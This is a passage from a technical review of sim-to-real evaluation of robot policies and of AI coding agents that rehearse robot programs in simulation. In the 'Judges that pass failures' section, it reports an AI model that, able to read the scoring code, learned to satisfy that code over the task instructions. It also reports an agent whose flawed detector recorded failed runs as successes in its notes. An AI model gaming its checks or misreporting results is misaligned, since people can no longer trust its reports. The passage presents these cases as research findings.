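The averages combine very different results. In VLA-Arena, r was 0.99 when the experimenters reworded the instructions and 0.24 when they altered the images. SIMPLER's low average comes from tasks the experimenters set up themselves, so it doesn't contradict the good results SIMPLER's developers reported for their own tasks. The experimenters also did only five real runs for each policy, task and type of change, or about 45 per policy across all tasks. A success rate from 45 runs has a standard error of up to 7 points, so a rank violation of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

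One task in REALM was to put a banana in a box. The experimenters also replaced the banana with a carrot, a corn cob, a hotdog, a cucumber or a zucchini, and gave the policies a little practice with each object. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the five policies did not. An engineer without a model of the exact object may therefore still be able to choose between policies, but not to predict how often the chosen one will succeed.

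The weakest agreement between simulated and real results comes from Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*. Their tool, PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, uses an AI model to estimate from video how much of a task the robot has completed at each moment. They applied it to RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated half and a real half, and compared how nine policies ranked in each half. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.58, depending on whether they ranked policies by success, by the furthest progress in each run, or by how close the failed runs came to success.

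These figures are low partly because of how the comparison was made. The rankings cover the whole benchmark, and only six tasks appear in both halves, so a policy's rank may change because the tasks did. The policies also rarely succeeded on the real robot, with success rates from zero to 17 percent. The published percentages fit 170 real runs for most policies, which would mean that the policy in second place succeeded 8 times and the two tied for sixth place 3 times each, so a few lucky runs could reorder most of the list.

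Liu and colleagues' comparison of the six shared tasks is more informative. Policies completed much less of the task on the real robot than in simulation when classifying objects, hanging mugs or inserting tubes. The drop was smaller for some policies when stacking bowls and sweeping blocks, and on average policies completed slightly more of the pen-holder task on the real robot. Hanging and inserting leave little room for error, whereas a bowl can land a centimetre off and still be stacked. Hanging and inserting also depend on forces between surfaces, which simulators often model inaccurately.

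The simulators with high correlations copied the particular scene used in the real test. Most of their tasks tolerated small position errors, and their policies ranged from hopeless to nearly perfect, so they were easy to rank correctly. RoboDojo had none of these advantages. SimFoundry's simulated success rates were far too low on the long tasks, whereas RoboDojo's simulated progress was too high on the precise ones, so an engineer cannot correct simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

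### Policies do best where they trained

Ranawaka and colleagues also report results that cast doubt on using the same simulator for training and testing. For the three long tasks, they trained some versions of π0.5 only on simulated demonstrations and others only on real ones, then ran each version both in simulation and in reality.

| Task | Trained in simulation: simulated success | Trained in simulation: real success | Trained on real data: simulated success | Trained on real data: real success |
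|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 88% | 96% | 64% | 100% |
| Store marker | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Throw away trash | 48% | 20% | 4% | 48% |

In simulation, the version trained on simulated data succeeds more often on all three tasks, averaging 65 percent against 29 percent for the other version. On the real robot it succeeds less often on all three, averaging 45 percent against 69 percent. An engineer who used the simulator to choose between them would choose the worse version for every task. Simulated and real success had correlated at an r of about 0.9 on these tasks, but that correlation was measured only on policies trained on real data.

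Part of the reversal occurs because a network trained only on real images has trouble with simulated ones, and a network trained in simulation has trouble with real ones. The rest may come from simulator exploitation, which a policy can't learn without training in a simulator. A correlation measured on policies trained only on real data therefore doesn't carry over to policies trained in the simulator being tested.

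Giving every policy the same small amount of simulated practice can reduce the handicap. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* found that giving each policy a few demonstrations per task in REALM raised the average r from 0.79 to 0.88. Simulated scores predicted real ones better even though the policies did not necessarily improve at the tasks, and some got worse at stacking a cube. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator was worse at predicting which changes would hurt a policy than it had been with no practice. The paper suggests that the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and responded less to things like the wording of the instruction.

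### Video models as judges

Researchers can also test a robot's policy in a video model, with a person or another AI model judging the generated runs. Google DeepMind did this for policies from its Gemini Robotics family, using its video model Veo, and reported that predicted success rates correlated with real ones (r = 0.86) but were too low. The approach is especially attractive when real trials are expensive, and researchers have built a similar system, Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, for a surgical robot.

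An imperfect judge can produce exactly this combination of good correlation and wrong rates, even if the videos are perfect. Take the earlier example of a judge that is right 77 percent of the time about both successes and failures. If a policy's true success rate is p, the measured rate is

$$m = 0.77\,p + 0.23\,(1-p) = 0.23 + 0.54\,p$$

If a judge mislabels 22.5 percent of successes and the same share of failures, a policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 72 percent, and one that succeeds 10 percent of the time scores 28 percent. Over many policies, the correlation (r) between score and true success rate would be 1, and an engineer who knows how often the judge errs can calculate the true rate from the score. This no longer works if the judge errs more often for some policies than for others, for example because one policy tends to fail in ways that look like success. In that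 case, the scores can even rank the policies in the wrong order.

Errors in the generated video are harder to correct because nobody knows in advance how often they occur. Chen and colleagues found that video models follow unfamiliar actions less accurately. A policy that moves unlike the demonstrations may therefore get a less reliable score.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real runs

An engineer who can measure a simulator's errors on real runs can subtract them from its predictions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical method called SureSim, which estimates one policy's real success rate over a range of situations, such as different objects and starting positions.

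The engineer draws n situations at random and runs the policy in each of them twice, once on the robot and once in simulation. She then draws a much larger number of situations, N, and runs the policy in those in simulation only. The estimate of the real success rate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde x_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x_i)$$

Each run now counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The x̃ are the simulated-only runs, and x_i and y_i are the simulated and the real run in the same situation. The first average is the success rate in the simulated-only runs, and the second is the average difference between the real and simulated results in the paired runs. If the simulator is too optimistic by 20 points, the first average will be about 20 points too high and the second will be about −20, so adding them cancels the error. This works however bad the simulator is, as long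 as all the situations are random draws from the same range.

A bad simulator does make the estimate less precise. Its variance is the variance of a simulated run divided by N, plus the variance of the difference y − x divided by n. Since N can be huge, the second part dominates. Suppose 100 paired runs come out like this:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 52 | 8 |
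| Simulated failure | 2 | 38 |

The policy succeeded in 54 of 100 real runs and 60 of 100 simulated ones, so the correction to the simulated success rate is −6 points. If the policy then succeeds in 61 percent of 10,000 further simulated runs, the estimate is 55 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 49 to 61. The 100 real runs alone would give 54 percent, with an interval of 44 to 64. The engineer would need about 250 real runs to get an interval as narrow as the first without simulation.

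Now suppose the rates are the same but the simulated results don't predict which real runs fail. The simulated and real results then disagree in about 49 of the 100 pairs instead of 10, and the interval widens to about 14 points on either side, which is wider than if we ignored the simulator. A refinement of the method avoids this by multiplying every simulated result by a weight λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, only the real runs count. With the best λ and plenty of simulated runs, the number of real runs needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes in the same situation. A ρ of 0.8 cuts the real runs by 64 percent, 0.5 by 25 percent and 0.2 by 4 percent. Badithela and colleagues report saving over 20 to 25 percent of their robot trials, which by this formula corresponds to a ρ of roughly one half.

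This ρ differs from the r that most papers report. A simulator could give every policy exactly the right success rate and still be wrong about which runs fail. It would have an r of 1 and an average gap of zero, but it would be useless to SureSim. It would also be useless for rehearsal, because someone rehearsing a particular action needs to know how that action will end. Few of the results above test whether a simulator can predict individual runs. Ranawaka and colleagues deliberately matched only the range of starting positions between simulation and reality, not each position, so their runs don't form pairs.

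SureSim's interval also holds only for the range of situations from which the engineer drew the paired runs. If all of those runs involved dry cartons, the interval does not cover damp ones, and more simulated runs will not extend it. Trust in a simulator has to come from real trials on closely similar tasks. VLA-Arena predicted real results well when instructions were reworded but poorly when the lighting changed, so anyone who had checked it only with reworded instructions would have been badly misled about lighting.

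A perfect record on similar tasks still leaves some doubt after only a few trials. If the simulated outcome matches the real one in all of 30 paired runs, the simulator could still be wrong in roughly one run in ten. Ruling out an error rate above one in a hundred, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 300 paired runs with no mismatches.

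## What happened on first physical attempts

Success rates and correlations describe many runs, but someone who can act only once needs to know about the first. When people say that a robot did something "the first time", they can mean four different things:

- *No real training.* The gripper's policy learned to lift cartons only in simulation. This is zero-shot transfer, and the claim can be true even if the hand dropped its first 20 real cartons.
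- *The first run of a finished policy.* Engineers load the final network into the real hand, which lifts the next carton or drops it.
- *The first run after earlier versions failed.* The hand lifts a carton on the first try with its sixth policy, because the engineers learned the real friction from the cartons that the other five policies dropped.
- *A single attempt that nobody can repeat.* The carton holds a one-of-a-kind vase, and no later run can make up for a drop.

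Published success rates seldom record a first run in any of these senses. If a laboratory's robot drops 20 cartons, and then lifts 95 out of 100 after the friction in the simulation is corrected, the laboratory will probably report 95 percent. That is a fair estimate for the finished policy's next run in the same room, but it leaves out the 20 drops and may not hold in a warehouse. OpenAI trained its robot hand only in simulation, but its designers had adjusted the simulation after watching earlier versions on the robot. The report that ANYmal's policy for getting up after a fall worked on its first try is unusual because it describes a particular run.

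### Doyle's catch

A success rate also depends on how carefully the laboratory arranged the test. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) wrote that simulation and rapid prototyping had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". The safety researcher David Woods later named this problem *Doyle's catch* after the control engineer John Doyle. Alderson and Doyle argue that making something work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to keep it working when its parts and surroundings vary.

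A gripper needs little more than a policy and a motor to lift dry cartons from a clean table. In a warehouse, it also needs a slip sensor, a way to recognise damp cardboard, and a safe response when a worker reaches in. These additions would not raise its success rate on the clean table, so a demonstration there doesn't show that they are missing.

Alderson and Doyle mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996. Shortly after launch, software left over from Ariane 4 crashed the backup computer and, moments later, the main one. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number that recorded this became too large for the memory set aside for it. The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the simulations before launch had used software stand-ins for the computers that failed. It concluded that a ground test of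 a real computer with Ariane 5's planned flight path would have exposed the fault.

### Four machines that were costly to lose

Robots in laboratories can usually fail without serious consequences. In the next four cases, a failure could end the experiment, destroy the machine or make it impossible to recover. Three used policies trained in simulation. The fourth, a helicopter on Mars, flew with a conventional, hand-designed controller.

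A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles. If the plasma drifts into the wall, the experiment ends, and a large tokamak may be damaged. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy in simulation and ran it on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne without further adjustment. The policy read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes, and in one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

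TCV had been running since 1992, so the team knew the machine well. They used experimental data to choose how widely to vary the plasma's properties in training, and they included power-supply delays in the simulator. They also ended training episodes that entered conditions the simulator was known to get wrong, so the policy learned to avoid them. On the real machine, a conventional controller formed each plasma before the policy took over. Some errors in the plasma's shape and current persisted. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey et al., 2023) lists lower accuracy, lasting errors and long training times as drawbacks of reinforcement learning compared with conventional control.

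**Balloons in the stratosphere.** Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines to push them sideways, so they could only rise or sink until they found a wind blowing in a useful direction. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy trained to keep a balloon within 50 km of a ground station. The simulator used winds from historical weather records, with random variations added because the records lack fine detail. In flight, the policy combined a wind forecast with the balloon's measurements and accounted for the uncertainty in each.

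By 2019, Loon's balloons had flown about a million hours in total. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, the learned policy kept its balloons in range 79 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Loon's existing controller. No policy can keep a balloon in range when no reachable wind blows the right way. But a balloon that drifts away can often come back hours later, so the policy had many chances to correct a bad decision.

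*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between a drone called Swift and three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates. Swift used only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. The team first trained a policy in simulation and flew it on the real track for about 50 seconds. They used the recordings to model the simulator's errors in motion and perception, then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. By the time Swift raced, an earlier version had therefore already flown on the same track.

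Swift won 15 of its 25 races against human champions and recorded the fastest race time. It lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two by flying too slowly, so it crashed in about a third of its races. Human pilots could sometimes carry on after a crash, but Swift had not been trained to. It also relied on the track looking much as it had when the team collected the data.

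Ingenuity, NASA's 1.8 kg Mars helicopter, had to fly in air with about 1 percent of the density of Earth's. Radio signals from Earth took many minutes to reach it, so nobody could steer it. Its engineers combined simulation with tests in a large vacuum chamber filled with carbon dioxide at Martian pressure, where a cord pulled up on the helicopter to offset Earth's stronger gravity. An engineering model flew in the chamber for more than 75 minutes. Ingenuity itself flew in the chamber for about one minute, 5 cm above the floor.

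On Mars, a full-speed test of Ingenuity's rotors ended early when a safety timer ran out, and engineers changed the commands before trying to fly. On 19 April 2021, the helicopter climbed 3 metres, hovered and landed 39 seconds after take-off. On its sixth flight, it lost one camera image, which gave all later images the wrong timestamps. Its designers had not planned for this fault, and the helicopter rocked back and forth by more than 20 degrees. It still landed safely because they had given the controller a generous stability margin and programmed it to ignore the camera just before touchdown.

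NASA had hoped its Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, would make up to five flights, and it made 72. The last, in January 2024, was over sand ripples with few features for the camera to track. NASA investigators concluded that the helicopter probably miscalculated its sideways speed, hit a slope hard and tilted so abruptly that its blades snapped.

| Machine | Physical data beforehand | Feedback during the attempt | Result | What went wrong |
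|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV tokamak | Decades of experiments on the same machine | 92 magnetic measurements, 10,000 times a second | Held several plasma shapes with no real training | Lasting errors in shape and current |
| Loon balloons | About a million flight hours; weather records | Position and measured winds, over hours and days | In range 79% of the time, against 72% for the old controller | Out of range for a fifth of the time |
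| Swift drone | About 50 seconds of flight by an earlier policy on the same track | Onboard camera and motion sensors | Won 15 of 25 races | Eight losses from collisions |
| Ingenuity | Flights in a chamber at Martian pressure | Camera, laser altimeter and motion sensors | First flight succeeded; 72 flights in all | Lost track of its motion over bare sand |

Ingenuity's first flight comes closest to a single, unrepeatable attempt, because a crash would have ended the project. Its team had rehearsed that short hover in thin air with real hardware on Earth. The other three projects could use data from the same machine, or the same kind of machine, in normal operation. All four systems could also make corrections many times during an attempt. These cases are a favourable sample because the three learned policies appeared in *Nature*, where a project that had lost its balloon or its plasma on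 the first try would have been much less likely to appear.

### From 25 to 97.5 percent

Four papers from 2026 report how often policies succeeded on real robots after training only in simulation. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each success rate.

| Task | Real successes | Success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an ultrasound probe to a target view | 390 of 400 | 97.5% | 95–99% |
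| Tabletop manipulation, with object positions supplied | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 69–96% |
| Humanoid walking, fetching and placing | 40 of 60 | 66.7% | 54–77% |
| Tabletop tasks, most of which need the right grip | 10 of 40 | 25% | 14–40% |

The ultrasound result comes from *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer …* (Qian, Luo and colleagues, 2026), in which a robot arm slid a probe over an artificial abdomen until the image showed a chosen organ or vessel. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (Magassouba, 2026) used a separate perception system to estimate where the objects were, so its small policy never had to interpret a camera image.

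*Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Unitree G1 humanoid on three tasks, such as walking to a table and moving a banana into a basket. *AffordSim* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm on four tasks. Putting a banana on a plate works with any stable grip, but the other three tasks require holding an object by the right part. To hang a mug on a rack, for example, the robot must hold the cup and leave the handle free. The best of the five policies, π0.5, succeeded in 25 percent of its trials, and the worst failed all 40.

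The tasks differed in breadth and length. The ultrasound robot did one kind of job on one artificial patient with one scanner, while the humanoid had to complete several different steps in a row. In 20 attempts at the banana task, the humanoid reached the table 20 times, picked up the banana 15 times and put it in the basket 12 times. Li and colleagues found a similar drop in success from step to step in simulation. When π0.5 had to stack three cubes, it picked up the first in 93 percent of runs but finished the stack in 47 percent.

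On the same four tasks, π0.5 succeeded 93, 61, 67 and 34 percent of the time in simulation, an average of 64 percent. On the real arm it succeeded 4, 2, 3 and 1 times out of 10, an average of 25 percent. The easiest and hardest tasks were the same in both. The low real-world average therefore partly reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than poor transfer. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable because the policies trained on differently varied data, but much of the drop from 64 to 25 percent probably comes from the change to real hardware.

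The ultrasound probe pressed on the abdomen throughout, but a separate controller kept the force steady, and the learned policy decided only how to slide and tilt the probe. A wrong move delayed the robot slightly, and it had 60 seconds to correct it. All ten of its failures were timeouts. By contrast, an arm that has mistakenly gripped a mug by the handle can't fix the mistake by moving a little further, and a cup that has fallen off a shelf may be broken.

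Yang and colleagues rebuilt their test room from smartphone pictures and worked out the exact position of the robot's head camera from video of its arms. With 100 simulated demonstrations of the banana task, a policy trained on images from an ordinary 3D model of the room completed the task in 3 of 20 attempts. A policy trained on more realistic images, built from the smartphone pictures, completed it in 7 of 20.

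Simulation also let the robot practise situations that were missing from the real demonstrations. When the team changed the robot's starting point, moved the objects or swapped them for others, a policy trained only on simulated data succeeded in 69 of 100 trials. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations per task succeeded in 23. The first policy had practised in these arrangements, so the result shows how useful extra practice in simulation is, not how a robot copes with surprises.

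### Same robot, same task, different simulator

The clearest evidence on calibration comes from a comparison in which only the simulator changed. Qian and colleagues trained policies with five image generators, each of which turned a simple drawing of the anatomy into a realistic ultrasound picture, then tested them on the same target with the same robot. The policy trained with their own generator succeeded in 100 of 100 simulated runs and 98 of 100 real ones. The other four each succeeded in 92 to 100 simulated runs and 0 to 7 real ones. The policy that never succeeded in reality was trained with the generator that made the most realistic single images.

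Qian and colleagues explain this by how the image *changes* when the probe moves. Suppose the probe is a distance e from its target. In simulation, each correction shrinks that distance, on average, to a fraction ρ of what it was. If the simulated image responds to motion differently from the real one, the correction will be slightly wrong, and the error grows with the size of the movement. In simplified form, their result is

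$$e_{t+1}\le(\rho+CKL)\,e_t+\beta$$

L is how quickly the mismatch in the image's response grows with movement size. K is the size of the policy's movements relative to its distance from the target, and C is how strongly the mismatch disturbs the next position. β covers errors that don't depend on movement, such as random flicker in the image.

With ρ = 0.7, a starting distance of 50 mm, and β left out, the simulated probe gets within 3 mm of the target after 8 corrections. If the mismatch adds 0.2, the fraction becomes 0.9 and the probe needs 27 corrections. With a modestly larger mismatch that adds 0.3, the attempt can fail, because the fraction reaches 1 and the formula no longer guarantees that the probe gets any closer.

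The researchers found such a sharp drop in performance. They distorted how the simulated anatomy changed as the probe moved, without making individual images look much worse, and trained a new policy at each level of distortion.

| Average distortion | Simulated successes (of 100) | Real successes (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 mm | 99 | 100 |
| 5.0 mm | 100 | 73 |
| 5.5 mm | 100 | 2 |

The simulated score did not show that the policy would do worse in real runs. A cleaner test used a simulator built from real ultrasound pictures, each stored with the scanner's position, and made it return pictures from slightly wrong positions. With an average shift of 5 mm, the policy succeeded in all 100 simulated runs and 69 real ones. With 10 mm, it succeeded in 78 simulated runs and 11 real ones.

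An engineer could not have used the team's measure of the mismatch to predict how a first run would go. Their learned simulator and the simulator built from stored pictures both had values of about 30, but the first led to 98 real successes out of 100 and the second to only 4. Another generator, with a value of 43, led to 7 successes, while a distorted version of the team's own simulator, with a value of 133, led to 100. The measure did track real success within each of the two distortion experiments, but an engineer would need real trials to learn which values are safe. Computing the measure also requires recordings of the real probe in motion.

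The 97.5 percent figure also needs careful interpretation. The policy trained without images from the real robot, but the image generator had learned from real ultrasound scans. The policy was also tested only on an artificial abdomen, which doesn't breathe or reproduce the differences between patients.

### What a number of trials can prove

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

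$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single success on the first attempt is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Even a robot that fails a quarter of the time would get through ten attempts without a failure in about one of every 18 sets of ten. When a robot has completed more than about 20 runs without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

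Qian and colleagues chose 100 runs per target because they expected a success rate of about 97 percent and wanted to estimate it to within 4 percentage points. For the two targets on which all 100 runs succeeded, they report a range of 94.9 to 100 percent for the success rate, at a stricter confidence level of 98 percent. Most robot studies use far fewer trials. With 10 runs per task, as in *AffordSim*, a single run changes the success rate by 10 percentage points.

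The formula assumes that the next run will be like the earlier ones. Suppose a household robot always succeeds in nine kitchens out of ten and always fails in the tenth, perhaps because of a shiny worktop. If an engineer tests it 100 times in one randomly chosen kitchen, she has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. The table would then give a maximum failure rate of 3 percent, although the robot's real chance of failing in a new kitchen is 10 percent. If she tests it once in each of 29 kitchens instead, she has a 95 percent chance of finding the problem. For predicting a first attempt somewhere new, the number of different places matters more than the number of runs.

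Most one-off actions can't be tried 300 times beforehand, and Ingenuity's engineers hadn't flown 300 times under Martian conditions. They relied on a margin instead. The same reasoning applies to the gripper. A squeeze of 14 N holds the carton unless the coefficient of friction is below 0.36. If the engineer has measured a dozen cartons from the same batch and found values between 0.39 and 0.41, she has good reason to expect the first lift to succeed. Her confidence depends on the equation being right and on the next carton resembling the ones she measured.

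Ingenuity shows how that second condition can fail. After it survived 71 flights and landings, the formula would have put its failure rate at no more than about 4 percent per flight. But most of those flights had crossed ground with enough texture for the camera to follow. The 71st ended in an emergency landing over the sand ripples, and the 72nd took off from the same place.

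## AI models that write and rehearse robot programs

A general-purpose AI model can also write a robot's instructions as ordinary computer code, run the code in a simulator, use the record of the run to work out why it failed, and revise it. Researchers call a model that works this way a *coding agent*. Companies first built coding agents to repair software, and in 2026 robotics teams began using them widely on robots.

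For the gripper, an agent might write a program that finds the carton in the camera image, places a finger on each side, squeezes with 10 N and lifts. If the simulator has the right friction, μ = 0.4, the agent will see in the log that the hand rose 20 cm and the carton stayed on the table. It can conclude that the carton slipped, and rewrite the program to lift 1 cm, look again, and squeeze harder if the carton has not moved. Reinforcement learning would need many episodes to find the same change, because it has only a score to learn from, while the agent has the log and whatever it already knows about slippery boxes. An engineer can also read the finished program, which is very hard to do with a network's weights.

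This is the closest of the current methods to rehearsal, because the same code runs in simulation and on the robot. It is also vulnerable to errors in the simulator. For example, if the simulator wrongly sets the friction coefficient μ to 0.5, the 10 N program succeeds in simulation, so the agent has no failure to fix.

### Why robot programs come without tests

An agent that repairs software can usually run the project's own tests after every change. Many of these tests take seconds, give the same result each time and define what counts as correct. In their survey of AI-written programs for the physical world, Li and colleagues point out that physical tasks come with no such tests. "Lift the carton" doesn't specify how high, or whether the carton must stay upright. Two lifts with the same program can end differently, and if a drop dents the carton, the next test isn't the same. The agent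 can print any variable in its own code, but it has to infer the carton's weight and friction from sensors.

The survey also describes a station with two real arms where agents took about 1.5 to 45 hours to succeed for the first time, depending on the task.

A simulator makes testing easy again, mainly because it can return to an earlier moment. On the Embodied First Exam benchmark, OpenAI's AI model GPT-6 Astra solved 28 percent of 391 simulated core tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and could not reset the scene. With unlimited resets and saved states, which a real robot cannot offer, it solved 53 percent. In two-thirds of those successes, the final run started from a saved state, so the model had retried a hard stage without repeating the easy ones. When it was instead given the exact position of every object, which a real robot also cannot provide, it solved 45 percent.

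### Judges that pass failures

In a simulator, a short piece of code usually decides whether each try succeeded by checking where the objects ended up, and this code can be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an audit of seven simulated benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One checker counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin, and another counted a dropped carton as a success. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4 to 53.2 percent, which moved it from last place to first.

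In studies that report the direction of errors, judges that look at camera images mostly err by accepting failures as successes. One judge marked 61 of 101 failed runs as successful.

A lenient success detector does more damage when an agent learns from its results. In the SEAR benchmark, one agent had to build its own detector and calibrated it on sixteen tries. The detector then reported success on 699 later runs and was wrong about 91 percent of them. Each result ended the attempt, and the agent recorded it in its notes as fact. That agent scored 4.6 percent, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent.

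Knowing exactly how a task is scored can mislead a model too. In another experiment, one AI model could read the code that scored each task, and a second learned only whether each try had passed. The researchers used 16 tasks whose scoring code disagreed with the written instructions. By the original scoring, the first model succeeded 51.6 percent of the time and the second 27.8 percent. When the researchers rescored the same runs according to the instructions, the success rates were 45.0 and 47.2 percent. Reading the scoring code had taught the first model to satisfy that code, much as a policy can learn to exploit a simulator's physics.

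### A practice scene from one recording

In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) obtain the missing tests from a single recording of a real robot completing the task. Their eight tabletop tasks include putting an apple in a bowl, stacking cups, opening a drawer and sweeping with a brush. The recorded robot, an xTrainer, has two arms with simple grippers. Each recording contains colour and depth images, joint angles and gripper commands.

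The team first rebuilds the scene in a physics engine, much as SimFoundry does from a video. Here GPT-6 Astra models each object's shape, and the system scales the shapes to fit the depth readings.

The end of the recording defines success, for example as the apple resting inside the bowl after the gripper has let go. A person confirms this definition once per task. When the task was to set a carton on a box, a program that knocked the carton flat scored 100 percent on a loosely worded test and zero on one that required the carton to stand upright, as in the recording.

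Next, the team checks the copy against the recording. The simulated robot carries out the recorded commands in open loop. Those commands put the real apple in the bowl, so they should do the same in a good copy. The system also compares the outlines of the simulated objects with those in the real images. Neither check can detect a wrong mass or friction coefficient, so the team varies mass and friction during practice.

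Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, then practises by running its program on 20 layouts in which the objects have moved a few centimetres and turned. The program logs how each step ended and saves pictures. Claude looks for the earliest step that went wrong and rewrites it. On the apple task, an early version left the apple hanging beside the bowl because it tried to move the arm to one fixed height. Claude replaced that move with a series of tries at lower and lower heights.

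Two rules guard against misleading simulation results. A new version of the program replaces the old one only if it succeeds more often on 20 other layouts. The program may also use only information that the real robot's cameras and joints would provide, not the simulator's internal state or the scoring code.

Practice took 2 to 8 rounds, or 100 to 320 simulated episodes, for each task and robot. The agent's first programs had an average success rate of 27 percent on 50 new simulated layouts and never succeeded on the four hardest tasks. Its final programs averaged 97 percent.

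The log seems to be essential on hard tasks. When Sun and colleagues told the agent only whether each run had succeeded, its programs for two of the hardest tasks reached success rates of 12 and 0 percent after eight rounds. With the full log, they reached 100 and 98 percent in three and five rounds. Easier failures may not need a diagnosis. Li and colleagues describe a study in which a smaller model recovered from 85 percent of its failures when it received a standard hint for the type of failure, and from 86 percent when the hint was for the wrong type.

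### Practising in the wrong scene

Sun and colleagues also introduced errors into their copied scenes, let the agent practise there, and tested the resulting programs in the unaltered copies. Many errors did little harm. A program for putting a mug in a box reached 100 percent success after practice with objects 10 or 20 percent too large, or with a table 2 cm too low. The agent often revised its programs to base a movement on something the cameras could measure, such as the rim of a cup, and a program like this adjusts to the correct size.

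In the cup-stacking task, an error in the simulation hid a flaw in the program, as it would for the gripper with μ = 0.5. The agent's first program released the cup at the wrong height and succeeded only 18 percent of the time in the undamaged copy. When the simulated table was 2 cm too low, that height happened to be right, and the program succeeded in 98 percent of practice episodes, so the agent found almost nothing to fix. In three runs, the final programs succeeded 18 to 20 percent of the time in the undamaged copy, compared with 96 percent when the agent practiced there.

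The check against the recording flagged 13 of the 16 errors in size or position that made a working program fail, including every lowered table. The three it missed were enlarged objects. All of these tests compared one simulated scene with another, so they measure how much known errors matter but do not show which errors the undamaged copies still had.

### Four real robots

The team then ran the unchanged programs on real robots, with no AI model choosing the movements. Three of the robots had no recording of their own, so an agent wrote and practised their programs in the scenes built from the xTrainer's recordings. Each robot made ten attempts at each task, with the objects placed by hand in varied positions.

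| Robot | Tasks | Success in simulation | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrainer | 8 | 97% | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| Franka, two arms | 8 | 96% | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| ARX LIFT2, two arms | 8 | 80% | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 4 | 84% | 13 of 40 (33%) |

Altogether, 223 of 280 real trials succeeded. The Franka's result is the most encouraging because the robot succeeded 95 percent of the time at tasks nobody had shown it.

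Sun and colleagues also checked whether simulation predicted the outcomes of individual trials on two robots, which correlations between success rates cannot show. They used the first camera image from each real trial to recreate its starting layout in the simulator, then ran the same program. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 95 percent of 80 trials on the xTrainer and 90 percent of 80 on the LIFT2.

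The lower figure is the better evidence, because the xTrainer succeeded so often that always predicting success would have been right in 91 percent of its trials, compared with 76 percent of the LIFT2's. The totals also imply that the simulated run failed in at least 11 of the LIFT2's 19 real failures and at least 3 of the xTrainer's 7. A robot has its first camera image before it moves, so a simulation run at that point could have warned of those failures. The team ran its simulations only after the trials and did not test this.

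The humanoid did much worse. Its success rate on the same four tasks fell from 84 percent in simulation to 33 percent in reality, and on cup stacking from 100 percent to 3 in 10. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the robot's balance. A separate controller shifts the G1's body whenever its arms move, but the team had fixed the lower body in place in the simulator. The program estimates where the objects are before each step, then carries out the movement without correcting for any shift. If the body moves 3 cm while the hand is reaching for a cup, the hand can arrive 3 cm from where it should be. Practice with a fixed body could not have revealed this problem.

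This explanation is plausible but untested. The team did not report how far the body moved, or try the real robot with its body held still. The G1 was also the only robot with five-fingered hands, so errors in simulating the fingers' contact with objects may have contributed. One weakness of the hands did appear in simulation, where the fingers could not hold a flat brush handle firmly and the G1 succeeded at sweeping only 32 percent of the time.

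According to Li and colleagues, researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. The few other results vary widely. In one study, an agent's programs solved 10 tasks in reconstructed scenes, and 8 of those on the real robot. In another, a program for plugging in a charger that an agent developed entirely in simulation failed every real trial because the robot could not grasp the plug. When the agent worked on the real arms and consulted the simulator along the way, its final program succeeded every time. That comparison is based on only one development run for each method.

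### When the model fails in both worlds

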